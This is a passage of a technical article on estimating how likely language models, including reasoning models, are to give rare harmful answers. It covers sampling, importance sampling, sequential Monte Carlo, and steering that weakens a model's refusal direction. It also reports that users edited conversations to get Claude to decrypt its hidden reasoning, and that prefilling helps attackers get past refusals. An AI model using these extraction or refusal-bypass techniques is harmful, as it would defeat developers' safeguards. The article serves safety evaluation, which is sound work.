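Reading the trace takes much less compute, but it is a poor substitute. When other language models tried to pick out the important steps from the text alone, the best scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task did better, especially on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but on traces that ended in a correct answer they reached only 10–20% of the maximum. These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly with the reasoning mode off, so they may not carry over to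 the largest systems. Still, a summary contains less than the full text, so reading one would probably not work better.

### What each kind of access gives

| Access | Example | Exact values | Estimates only | Not available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, with the trace hidden | GPT-6.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | None | Answer marginal and harmful-answer probability, if the answers are common enough to appear | Probability of a trace, conditional answer probability, posterior over traces |
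| Log-probabilities of the model's own replies, with reasoning off | GPT-5.4 at effort "none" | Probability of each reply drawn, with reasoning off | Harmful-answer probability with reasoning off | Any probability with reasoning on, except by switching it on and sampling |
| Visible traces and prefix access, without probabilities | The method of Du and colleagues | None | Answer marginal, conditional answer probability, probability of the answer from any point in a trace | Exact value of any of these |
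| Likelihood access to traces and answers | Any open-weight model | Joint probability of a chosen trace and answer, conditional answer probability | Answer marginal, if the tester can also sample traces | Exact answer marginal, in general |
| White-box access | gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Qwen models | As for likelihood access, plus every token probability along the way | Answer marginal, harmful-answer probability, posterior over traces | Exact answer marginal, in general |

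The values in the "exact" column are subject to small numerical differences between runs.

### Why companies withhold access, and what auditors could be given

Anthropic says its reason is to prevent distillation, the training of another model on Claude's outputs, which others have done without permission and often through thousands of fake accounts. Encryption alone did not prevent it, because a user could edit the conversation before a block of reasoning and get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. Anthropic also argues that the copied models can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI says in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* that it shows only summaries "for safety". O'Reilly reports that companies also want the model to be able to reason uncensored. The article adds that log-probabilities would make distillation faster, since each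 example would carry more information, and that prefilling helps attackers get past a model's refusals.

The same article argues that APIs should provide the full reasoning, at least the top 20 log-probabilities for every token, including reasoning tokens, and the ability to prefill, stop and branch a reply. It says that developers in medicine and law need these tools to find out why a model failed, and that companies could screen for prefill attacks with the classifiers they already run on prompts. McCanna looked for Claude's reasoning in his own session logs and found an encrypted signature with no text. He warns developers not to promise anyone an audit trail based on such logs.

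The risk of distillation is a strong reason not to show traces to every customer, but a weaker reason to refuse a few vetted auditors, who would need far fewer outputs than someone training a model. Auditors also would not always need to see the traces. A company could restart a hidden trace on its own servers, from a point the auditor chooses, and return only the answers. It could also sample new traces, keep them private, and, after each one, report the model's probability for an answer the auditor chose.

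The auditor would have to trust that the reported probabilities came from the model the public uses, but could partly check them. Their average for a given answer should match the share of ordinary runs that end in that answer, apart from sampling error. This check wouldn't work for very rare answers, because the auditor would see none in the ordinary runs.

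## How well can an answer's probability be estimated from sampled traces?

Sampling can estimate an answer's probability well if the answer appears in at least a few runs out of a hundred. The methods differ in how they choose traces and what they compute from each one, and those that need more access to the model can often work with fewer traces. The examples in this section use the toy case from the first section, where the harmful answer has a marginal probability of 0.0174. The next section covers the further problems that much rarer answers raise.

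### Counting and voting

The simplest estimate of p(y|x), or p for short, is the share of runs that end in the answer. It is unbiased, meaning that it equals p on average, and its variance with n runs is p(1 − p)/n. In the toy case, 1,000 runs produce the answer about 17 times, and the estimate has a typical error of 0.0041, almost a quarter of the true value. Reducing this error to a tenth of the true value takes about 5,600 runs. Counting needs only sampling access, so it works even when the company hides the traces.

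The tester needs a rule for when two replies count as the same answer. The rule is simple when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter. For long answers, the tester has to count all the replies that belong to a set such as U, and the estimate includes the mistakes of the judge that decides which replies belong.

Self-consistency uses the same counts to return the most common final answer among several sampled traces. Phan and colleagues describe this as an estimate of which answer has the highest marginal probability, and use 40 samples per question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, one of their baseline models got 58.6% right when it always chose the most probable next token and 73.8% with self-consistency.

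Picking the most likely answer is easier than estimating its probability. If two answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the first wins a majority vote over 40 sampled traces about 87% of the time, but its share of the votes typically differs from 0.6 by nearly eight percentage points.

### Averaging the conditional probabilities

With likelihood access, a tester can record more than a hit or a miss for each trace. They draw traces z₁, …, zₙ from the model, compute the probability of the chosen answer after each, and average:

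p(y|x) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ p(y|x, zᵢ).

This estimate is also unbiased, and its variance is never higher than that of counting. The reason is that the variance of a single count splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var[p(y|x, z)] + E[p(y|x, z) × (1 − p(y|x, z))].

The first part of the variance comes from the choice of trace. The second comes from drawing an answer at random after the trace, and it can't be negative. Computing p(y|x, z) removes the second part because the tester no longer draws an answer. In the toy case, the variance is 0.0171 = 0.0080 + 0.0091, so removing the second part reduces the number of traces needed for a typical error of a tenth of the probability from about 5,600 to about 2,600.

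Averaging helps less the more the trace settles the answer. If every trace gives the answer a probability of 0 or 1, as Phan and colleagues assume for question answering, the second part is zero and averaging has no advantage over counting. If the trace has no effect on the answer, a single trace gives the exact marginal probability.

Averaging is also useful for long answers because it gives a positive estimate for a particular wording that the tester might never see twice, which consensus sampling needs. But the estimate is biased upward if it includes the trace that produced the wording. Suppose the model writes a wording after one trace, and the tester scores it under 16 traces including that one. The estimate is then at least a sixteenth of the wording's probability after its own trace, even if such traces are one in a million. Scoring the wording only under fresh traces removes this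 bias, but if the traces that favour it are rare, the fresh ones will usually include none of them and the estimate will be too low.

The probability of a set of answers U is even harder to estimate, because p(U|x, z) is itself a sum over wordings. Zhou and colleagues compare two ways to estimate such a sum for a single trace, using the set of correct answers. The first picks a wording from the set at random, computes its probability and multiplies by the size of the set. The second samples answers and counts how many belong to the set. The first method is exact when there is only one correct wording. But with 1,000 wordings and a total probability of 0.2, its worst-case variance is about 40, compared with 0.16 for counting.

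A tester can still gain most of the benefit by drawing several answers after each trace and counting them. With ten answers per trace, the toy case needs about 2,900 traces. The tester must be able to restart from the end of a trace, but doesn't need token probabilities. The additional answers can take little extra time. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a similar procedure on competition mathematics, in which writing the traces took 81% of the time and writing 32 short answers took 3%.

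### Drawing traces from a proposal

In the toy case, nearly all the remaining error comes from the traces in which the model talks itself into complying. They make up half of the marginal but appear once in a hundred draws. A tester could draw them more often and correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. The tester draws traces from another distribution q, called the proposal, and multiplies each result by an importance weight, the model's probability of the trace divided by the proposal's:

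p(y|x) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [p(zᵢ|x) / q(zᵢ)] × p(y|x, zᵢ).

The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every trace that can lead to the answer. The tester needs each trace's probability under both the model and the proposal, which requires more access than counting does.

Suppose the proposal draws the three kinds of trace equally often and otherwise matches the model. An early refusal then contributes 0.60 × 3 × 0.001 = 0.0018, a wavering trace 0.0234 and a complying trace 0.0270. The average is still 0.0174, but the values are much closer together.

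| Method in the toy case | Variance per trace | Traces for a typical error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.0171 | 5,600 |
| Counting ten answers after each trace | 0.0089 | 2,900 |
| Averaging p(y\|x, z) | 0.0080 | 2,600 |
| Proposal that draws each kind equally often | 0.00012 | 41 |
| Exact posterior as proposal | 0 | 1 |

The ideal proposal is the posterior over traces, which by Bayes' rule is p(z|x, y) = p(z|x) × p(y|x, z) / p(y|x). If we use it as q, everything cancels except the answer marginal, p(y|x), so every trace gives that same value. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues note more generally, in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), that the weights for sums over text have zero variance when the proposal is exact.

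Evaluating this proposal requires p(y|x), the number the tester is trying to estimate. Sampling from the proposal is also intractable, as the satisfiability example showed. Running the model and keeping only the traces that end in y amounts to counting. Drawing the trace from the posterior one token at a time would require the probability of the answer after each candidate token, which is again a sum over traces.

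A tester who could quickly sample traces from the posterior, starting from any prefix, could also quickly estimate p(y|x). They draw many traces and record the share that begin with the most common first token. They then fix that token, draw again and record the share with the most common second token, continuing until the trace is complete. The product of these shares estimates p(z|x, y) for the resulting trace z. The chain rule gives p(z, y|x) exactly, and dividing it by the product estimates p(y|x). If the model chooses among 20 tokens at each step, each share is easy to estimate because none is below about one in 20. The hardness results for small relative error therefore apply to sampling from the posterior too.

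### Approximating the posterior

An approximate posterior can still be a good proposal, but for long traces it has to be very close to the true posterior. Suppose the proposal's token probabilities are typically off by 10%, so that each token contributes an independent factor with mean 1 and variance 0.01 to the importance weight. Over 1,000 tokens, the variance of the product is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, or about 21,000. Reducing the typical relative error to 10% would then take about two million traces, far more than plain counting needs in the toy case.

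Most work on approximating the posterior aims to train better models. It uses traces that lead to known correct answers as training data and doesn't need the value of p(y|x).

Phan and colleagues developed an early method of this kind, TRICE, in 2023. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which reaches a target distribution through a series of random updates. TRICE stores one trace for each training question, at first from a model that may have the correct answer in its prompt. At each step, the current model writes a new trace, which replaces the stored one only if it leads to the correct answer. After enough steps, this produces traces from the posterior, but hard questions keep the same trace for a long time because new correct traces are rare.

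On the 27 difficult reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, TRICE scored 73.1% with voting, compared with 65.3% for rejection sampling, which draws several traces and keeps the correct ones. On GSM8K, rejection sampling did better, scoring 87.0% to TRICE's 82.3%.

Phan and colleagues had also tried importance weights, which tended to favour short traces. When the proposal differs from the model, most tokens lower the weight slightly, and only rare traces with very large weights offset this. A small sample usually contains none of these, so the traces with the fewest tokens get the largest weights. In some runs, training on these weights shortened the traces until they were empty. With more careful settings, the proposal, which had the correct answer in its prompt, learned to reason much as the model would and then insert that answer even when it didn't follow from the reasoning, which the model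 would almost never do. In one run, the average logarithm of the ratio of the proposal's probability to the model's was 42.5 in the final part of the trace, which corresponds to an importance weight below 10⁻¹⁸.

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) trains a copy of the model as a *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, to write each trace with a probability proportional to p(z, y|x). The training compares a trace with its own shorter beginnings, so the unknown factor p(y|x) cancels. If training were perfect, dividing p(z, y|x) by the copy's probability for the trace would give p(y|x) for every trace. A tester could therefore use the spread of these ratios to judge how far the copy is from the posterior.

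The paper reports task accuracy for its reasoning experiments. In one, a model with 6 billion parameters classified statements in film reviews as objective or subjective, by majority vote over ten traces. With 10 labelled examples, GFlowNet training reached 71.4% and ordinary fine-tuning 64.3%. With 50 examples, ordinary fine-tuning was slightly ahead, at 89.7% against 87.7%. The copy wrote its traces in this task with only the question in its prompt. To use the copy as a proposal for a chosen answer, a tester would want to include the answer as well, as the paper does for filling in missing sentences of stories.

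In 2025, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate model to generate traces, with the correct answer in its prompt. They first had the reasoning model write traces without the answer, then trained the generator on those traces, giving more weight to ones that often led to correct answers. They chose this order partly to avoid shortcuts such as copying the answer into the trace. The generator then wrote eight traces and answers for each of about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems, which they used to train the final model.

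The final model, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged 55.7% on mathematics tests, compared with 51.4% for a model trained only on the original traces. The average fell to 48.2% when the generator didn't have the answer in its prompt. Access to the answer therefore made the generated traces much more useful for training, but these scores don't measure how closely the traces followed the posterior.

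Zhou and colleagues also found that the ratio p(z|x)/q(z) varied too much over thousands of tokens. They replaced it with its geometric mean per token, which is the ratio raised to the power 1/|z|, where |z| is the number of tokens. For a 2,000-token trace, this turns a ratio of about two in a billion into 0.99. The smoother weights may work well for training, but averaging them no longer estimates p(y|x).

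### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling weighs a trace only once it is complete. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) weighs partial traces along the way, dropping unpromising ones and copying promising ones. It needs a function ψ that guesses, from a partial trace, how likely the answer is. Zhao and colleagues call this a twist function and train it. To estimate p(y|x) for a chosen answer, the algorithm runs as follows:

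1. Start K empty traces and set ψ to 1 for the empty trace.
2. Extend each trace by one token drawn from the proposal, which may be the model itself.
3. Give each trace a weight: the model's probability of the new token divided by the proposal's, times ψ after the token divided by ψ before it.
4. Record the average of the K weights.
5. Draw K traces from the current ones with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Some traces disappear and others now exist in several copies.
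6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the traces are complete. At the last step, use the true p(y|x, z) in place of ψ after the token.
7. Multiply the recorded averages. The product is the estimate of p(y|x).

A poor guess for ψ makes the estimate noisier but not biased, as long as ψ is never zero for a partial trace that could still lead to the answer. The best ψ is the true probability of the answer from each partial trace, but computing it requires the same intractable sum. The restarts that Du and colleagues used estimate this probability, but 50 restarts at every token would take far more computation than they save.

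SMC helps most when the route to an answer has several stages. Suppose a trace leads to the answer only if the model makes three choices in a row, each with probability 0.3, so the answer's probability is 2.7%. Out of 100 independent traces, about three will reach the answer, and the typical error of the estimate is 60% of the true value. If ψ distinguishes the traces that have passed each stage from those that haven't, SMC keeps about 30 at each stage and copies them back up to 100, which reduces the typical error to about 27%.

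However, copying traces can't recover a route that none of them has taken. In the toy case, 100 traces have a 37% chance of including no complying trace, and the estimate will then be about half the true value even if ψ is perfect. The proposal has to make complying traces more common.

Repeated copying also leaves fewer distinct traces. Wang and colleagues used SMC with 16 traces to sample from a distribution that favours likely traces, on 60 problems from the AIME, an American maths competition. On average, the final 16 traces descended from only about eight of the original ones. When they turned copying off, all 16 originals remained, but the weights became so uneven that the set was equivalent to only about four equally weighted traces. Splitting the 16 into eight pairs, with copying only within each pair, guarantees at least eight distinct ancestors.

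### Sharpening the answer marginal

Two methods from 2026 estimate answer marginals to choose better answers. Both aim to sample from a sharpened marginal, in which each answer's probability is proportional to a power of its original probability, p(y|x). For example, raising the probabilities of three answers from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the fourth power and rescaling gives 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. With higher powers, sampling gets closer to always choosing the most likely answer, which voting approximates.

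Earlier methods sharpened the probabilities of whole transcripts, and this can change which answer ranks first. In an example from Wang and colleagues, three traces with probability 0.2 each lead to answer a, and one with probability 0.4 leads to answer b. Squaring the four probabilities before adding them for each answer gives 0.12 for a and 0.16 for b, so b ranks first. Adding them for each answer and then squaring the totals gives 0.36 for a and 0.16 for b, which keeps a first.

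The Marginal Sharpening method of Arzhantsev and colleagues rests on an identity for whole-number powers. If z₁, …, z_K are independent traces from the model, then

p(y|x)ᴷ = E[p(y|x, z₁) × … × p(y|x, z_K)].

The algorithm draws 32 traces, divides them into groups of K, and writes a single answer one token at a time. To score each possible next token, it multiplies the probabilities that the K traces in each group give that token, then adds the products across groups, giving more weight to groups under which the answer so far is likely. This is approximate because it ignores how each token affects the sum over possible endings.

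The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics (MATH-500) and two programming tests.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled reply | 84.5% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Majority vote over 32 replies | 93.2% | 85.4% | 30.9% |
| Marginal Sharpening, 8 groups of 4 traces | 92.8% | 86.0% | 34.9% |
| Marginal Sharpening, 1 group of 32 traces | 92.4% | 87.8% | 34.3% |

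Voting is slightly better on mathematics, where software can recognise equivalent answers. It adds little on LiveCodeBench, because correct programs rarely match word for word and so split the vote. On a smaller Qwen model, Marginal Sharpening took about 3 minutes per HumanEval+ problem at the longest length limit, while a method that sharpens whole transcripts took 115 minutes.

Decoupled Marginal Sharpening, by Wang and colleagues, is closer to the averaging method above. It draws 16 traces with SMC, writes 32 candidate answers and scores each complete candidate under all 16 traces. It estimates a candidate's marginal probability by taking the weighted average of these scores, then chooses one candidate at random, favouring those with higher estimates. On three models and four sets of problems, it beat the best of the other methods tested by 0.34 to 10.07 percentage points. The comparison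 did not include majority voting, which had done slightly better than Marginal Sharpening on MATH-500.

The SMC step in this method samples traces from a sharpened distribution, so the average estimates a different marginal from p(y|x). This step can be left out by sharpening only the answers. The traces then follow the model's own distribution, and the estimate is the plain average of p(y|x, z). On the AIME problems with Qwen3-8B, expected accuracy was 66.5% without sharpening, 76.9% with only the answers sharpened, and 76.8% with both answers and traces sharpened and the traces split into pairs. Even without the SMC step, the software closes any trace that reaches the length limit and, for mathematics, writes the opening of the answer. The estimated probabilities therefore apply to this modified procedure and may differ from those of the model in ordinary use.

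Both papers measure whether the chosen answers are correct, but neither compares its estimated probabilities with brute-force values. Accuracy is a weak substitute, because if every estimate for a question were ten times too high, the method would still choose the same answers with the same frequencies. Arzhantsev and colleagues tested their token-by-token approximation against a more careful sampler on LiveCodeBench. In the 62 cases where both methods produced usable code, the programs were identical or had the same logic. Wang and colleagues replaced their SMC step with a sampler that needs much more computation and again measured accuracy.

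A direct check would be simple on an open-weight model. For a short answer, a tester could run the model 10,000 times and compare the share of runs that give that answer with the estimate from 16 or 32 traces. In the toy case, the share would typically be within 0.0013 of the true probability. A long answer would never appear twice in those runs, so the tester could instead limit the trace to a few tokens and compute the exact probability by summing over every possible trace. This would test the method only on very short traces, where errors in the importance weights have little room to compound.

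## Can importance sampling measure very rare answers?

For models that answer directly, importance sampling can measure probabilities of harmful answers of around one in ten thousand. The same formula holds for reasoning models, but the importance weights have to cover the whole trace and can become too uneven to use when the trace is long.

The number of runs that plain sampling needs rises quickly as the probability p falls. By the variance formula in the last section, estimating p with a typical error of 10% takes about 100/p runs. For a probability of one in a million, that is 100 million traces, or 200 billion tokens if each trace has 2,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 10¹¹ runs for a probability of 10⁻⁹.

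The last section used importance sampling on traces, but a proposal q can also supply the replies themselves. For a model without a trace, multiplying and dividing each term of the harmful-answer probability by q gives

p(U|x) = Σ_{y in U} p(y|x) = Σ_{y in U} q(y|x) × [p(y|x) / q(y|x)].

The sum on the right is an average over replies drawn from q. Each harmful reply contributes its importance weight, and every other reply contributes zero.

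A good proposal makes harmful replies common and raises the probability of each by about the same factor. Suppose harmful replies have a total probability of one in a million under the model and one in ten under the proposal. If the proposal raises the probability of each by a factor of 100,000, an estimate from 900 samples has a typical error of 10%.

Suppose there are two kinds of harmful reply, equally likely under the model, and the proposal writes one kind in 9.99% of samples and the other in 0.01%. Harmful replies still make up 10% of samples, but getting the error down to 10% now takes about 250,000 samples. With only 1,000 samples, there is a 90% chance that the second kind never appears, and the estimate is then about half the true value. The sample would show no sign of the problem, because all the weights in it would be equal. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage, and warn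 that weights can look stable because the important replies are missing.

### A less safe version of the target model

Angell and colleagues built their proposal model by altering the target, the model they wanted to test. Each layer of the network passes vectors of numbers, called activations, to the next. They averaged the activations over a set of harmful prompts and over a set of harmless ones, and used the difference to find a direction associated with refusal. Weakening the activations along this direction makes the model refuse less often. This technique, called activation steering, requires no training.

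Stronger steering produces more harmful replies, but it also makes the text less like the target model's, so the weights become more uneven. Angell and colleagues keep the proposal close to the target in two ways. They sample each token from a mixture of the two models, (1 − α) × steered + α × target, so no single token can multiply the weight by more than 1/α. They also use the steered model for only the first t tokens, then switch to the target. After the switch, the proposal and target probabilities are equal, so each token multiplies the weight by exactly 1.

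This leaves three settings to choose: the steering strength, α and t. They should bring the proposal q as close as possible in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to the ideal proposal r, which is the target's own distribution over harmful replies. The divergence of q from r is the average of ln(r/q) over samples from r, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as q gives less probability to the replies r produces.

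Nobody can sample from the ideal proposal directly, so Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method. They draw k replies under randomly chosen settings, then pick the setting φ that minimises

L(φ) = −(1/k) Σᵢ wᵢ × h(yᵢ) × ln q_φ(yᵢ|x),

where wᵢ is the importance weight and h(yᵢ) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. The winning setting gives high probability to the harmful replies that the target itself is most likely to write. Scoring another setting takes one pass over each saved reply and no new sampling. The researchers tuned on a tenth of the queries and then used a single proposal for all the queries to a given model.

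### Results on five open models

The main test used the 313 harmful queries from the first section, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's refusals). The five models were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B, none of which wrote a reasoning trace. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and replies scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

For comparison, the researchers also drew 10,000 ordinary samples per query. The share of queries with at least one harmful reply ranged from 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. When the models always chose the most probable token, those two shares were 0.3% and 16.6%. The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more queries with over 1,000 samples per query.

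With 1,000 samples from the proposal, most estimates were close to those from the 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time.

Angell and colleagues also measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, using 20 harmless but leading queries for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

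Rewording a prompt often changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. The researchers found this by having Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries. They checked the result by drawing 100 ordinary samples per prompt on a subset of 100 queries. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original queries and to 61% of their worst paraphrases. So even a precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the same question worded differently.

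### How far the estimates have been checked

The method requires white-box access, because steering changes the model's activations. Like counting, it also inherits the errors of the judge.

The comparison with plain sampling becomes weak at low probabilities. If a harmful reply appears 10 times in 10,000 samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. If the true probability is 10⁻⁴, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 samples contain no harmful reply, and queries for which this happened were left out of the comparison. At 10⁻⁵, only about one query in ten would remain in the comparison, and its plain-sampling estimate would be at least ten times too high. The paper also reports much smaller values, including 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4. Confirming that value to within 10% by plain sampling would take about 20 trillion runs.

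Another group got worse results when it reran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with a budget of 1,024 samples per run (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). For three categories of harm with probabilities of about 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, the average estimate over five runs was off by 31%, 44% and 129%, respectively. The average over five sets of 1,024 plain samples would typically be off by about 9%, 7% and 28%.

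These probabilities are too high to need importance sampling. The proposal also seems to have been poorly tuned, since in two of the three categories it produced harmful replies less often than the unaltered model. The rerun is therefore weak evidence about what a well-tuned proposal can do, but it shows that tuning can fail on a small budget. One reason, according to Yang and colleagues, is that choosing the settings requires examples of the rare behaviour, which may be hard to find.

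### Weights over a whole trace

Angell and colleagues only sketch the extension to reasoning models. The tester draws a trace and an answer together from the proposal, and the judge reads only the answer:

p(U|x) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [p(zᵢ, yᵢ|x) / q(zᵢ, yᵢ|x)] × h(yᵢ).

By the chain rule, the weight is a product with one factor for each token of the trace and the answer, across all turns if the conversation has several. Even a short answer therefore has a long product as its weight if it follows a long trace. A weight for the answer alone would vary less, but it would be p(y|x)/q(y|x), the ratio of two answer marginals that nobody can compute.

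Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that estimating the probability of a rare event takes roughly e^D samples, where D is the KL divergence of the proposal from the target's distribution over the samples in which the event occurs. For a reasoning model, those samples are the complete transcripts, trace and answer together, that end in a harmful answer. The result holds when the logarithm of the weight stays fairly close to its average, which they say is common in large systems.

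In plain sampling, the proposal is the model itself, so D = ln(1/p) and e^D is 1/p, the expected number of runs per harmful answer. For other proposals, the per-token divergences add up along the transcript.

| Proposal | Divergence D in nats | Samples, e^D |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, harmful-answer probability of one in a million | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 nats at each of 10,000 tokens | 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ |
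| 0.001 nats at each of 10,000 tokens | 10 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 nats at each of 50 tokens, none elsewhere | 5 | 150 |

For a probability of one in a million and a transcript of 10,000 tokens, the proposal beats plain sampling only if its average divergence is below about 0.0014 nats per token. For a reply of 200 tokens, the limit is 50 times higher. A steered model that works well as a proposal on short replies can therefore be far worse than plain sampling on long transcripts.

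The table gives the sample sizes at which estimates start to become usable, but reducing the error to 10% can take many more samples. In the last section's example, 1,000 token probabilities were each off by about 10%, which gives a divergence of about 5 nats and a threshold of about 150 samples. Reducing the typical error to 10% took two million samples, because rare, very large weights make the variance so large. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a case in which the variance is infinite but the divergence is finite. With far fewer samples than the threshold, the estimate is usually far too low, which matters for the bounds in the next section.

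Mixing the models at every token can still produce very large weights. With α = 0.1, each token can multiply the weight by up to 10, so 100 tokens can multiply it by up to 10¹⁰⁰. Choosing one model at random for the whole transcript is safer. If the tester uses the target in half of the runs and computes the weights for the combined proposal, no weight can exceed 2. The method then needs at most about twice as many samples as plain sampling, but it saves samples only if the steered half covers the harmful transcripts well.

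### When does a trace turn harmful?

Switching back to the target early keeps the product short. The remaining cost depends on how likely harm is at the switch. The total divergence is then

D = D(first t tokens) + average of ln(1/p(U|x, first t tokens)),

where the average is over transcripts that end in harm. Suppose steering the first 50 tokens costs 5 nats. If the model then goes on to a harmful answer half the time, the threshold is about 300 samples. If it does so one time in a thousand, the threshold is about 150,000. Switching early therefore works well only if the first part of the trace largely settles whether the answer will be harmful.

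It is unclear whether this is true of long traces. Du and colleagues found examples of both early and late decisions, but they used too few restarts to track a one-in-a-million outcome.

If harm usually depends on a late choice, the tester could steer only around that choice. But the choice may come at a different point in each trace, and the tester would need to recognise it before the model makes it. Steering lightly throughout the trace avoids having to find that point, but adds some divergence at every token.

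The method of Liu and colleagues avoids importance weights because it samples every token from the target model. It stops all partial replies at fixed checkpoints and groups together those that should have similar chances of becoming harmful. Each group then gets about the same number of continuations. If a group holds 1% of the total probability and receives 100 continuations, each continuation carries 0.01%. The final estimate is the total probability carried by the harmful replies, and it is unbiased however the tester forms the groups.

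The method's efficiency depends on how the samples are grouped, though. Liu and colleagues tested this on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters that produced a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. When they grouped partial stories by a toxicity score alone, the method needed about 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling. When they grouped by the model's activations at first and by the score later, the best version needed slightly less than half as many as plain sampling. The activations therefore carried some early information about a rare ending, at least in short stories.

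The samples also remained useful when the researchers widened the definition of toxicity, which raised the probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The new estimates were off by 1% to 14%. Reusing samples from a steered proposal gave an estimate 58% too low, because that proposal had concentrated on the original definition.

This approach looks more promising for long traces, since the weights don't shrink or grow with every token. But a judge that scores only answers can't score a trace that hasn't reached one yet, so the tester would probably have to group traces by their activations. Liu and colleagues tested the method only on models that answer directly.

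### Other ways to reach small probabilities

Yang and colleagues train the proposal by changing the model's weights. They replace the yes-or-no event with a smoother signal, such as the average log-probability of a target word, so training can start before the event has ever occurred. A penalty keeps the proposal close to the original model, and the software adjusts the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven.

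The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. In most of these events, a chosen token appeared in the output. The researchers could calculate accurate reference values for these by adding up the token's probability at each step until it first appeared. For such events below 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value on average. However, the outputs had at most 50 tokens, and harmful reasoning has no equally simple training signal.

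*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman et al., 2026) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. Each step cuts a complete text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to a score. The Markov chain samples from a distribution proportional to the model's probability times e^(−λφ), where φ is the score and λ sets how strongly the chain favours unusual scores. Because the model's probability cancels in the importance weight, the weight depends only on the score and a constant that has to be estimated.

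The chain may then fail to reach the rare texts at all. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Dorman and colleagues used a model with 8 million parameters to study how hard a story was to read and how probable its text was.

Wu and Hilton used models with one, two or four layers and measured how often a random input makes a given token the most probable one. They drew 2³² inputs, about four billion, to find the true values, but allowed each method only 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling did best. Another approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the activations and estimates how much of it lies in the region that produces the token. One version splits each activation vector into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them to turn n samples into n² artificial ones.

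Extrapolation was less accurate, but it can give a positive estimate without finding an input that causes the behaviour. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach with adaptive sampling of the activations. For a reasoning model, extrapolation would have to account for thousands of network passes, with a token chosen at random after each one.

| Work | Source of randomness | Rare event | Rarest value with an independent check |
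|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Model's reply | Harmful reply, sycophancy, hallucination | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Liu and colleagues | Model's reply | Toxic story, harmful reply | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Yang and colleagues | Model's reply, up to 50 tokens | Chosen tokens, profanity | About 10⁻⁹ |
| Dorman and colleagues | Model's reply | Unusual readability or text probability | Within reach of plain sampling |
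| Wu and Hilton | Input | A chosen token is the most probable | About 10⁻⁹ |

None of these experiments tested a reasoning model. The two that reached 10⁻⁹ used events that are easy to define and check.

### Forecasts for queries nobody has tested

A company also needs to know how its model will respond to queries that no tester has tried. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose harmful-answer probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For example, if one query in 10,000 is above τ, the chance is 63% for 10,000 new queries and nearly 100% for 100,000.

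Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and predicted the worst values in the other 70% fairly well. However, a share counted directly from test queries does not help when τ is above the highest value observed.

Jones and colleagues address this with extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a big sample. They fit the upper tail of the test results and extend it to the much larger number of queries expected in use. This let them predict how often queries would exceed a threshold that no test query had reached. The choice of curve had a large effect. A log-normal fit moderately underestimated the extreme values, and so severely underestimated how often dangerous queries would occur.

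These forecasts start from a probability for each test query, often the probability that the model produces a fixed harmful text. For a reasoning model, this probability is an answer marginal, which the tester has to estimate from sampled traces. If the sample omits the rare traces that lead to the harmful text, the forecast will start from values that are too low.

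## Do the estimates bound a harmful answer's probability from above or below?

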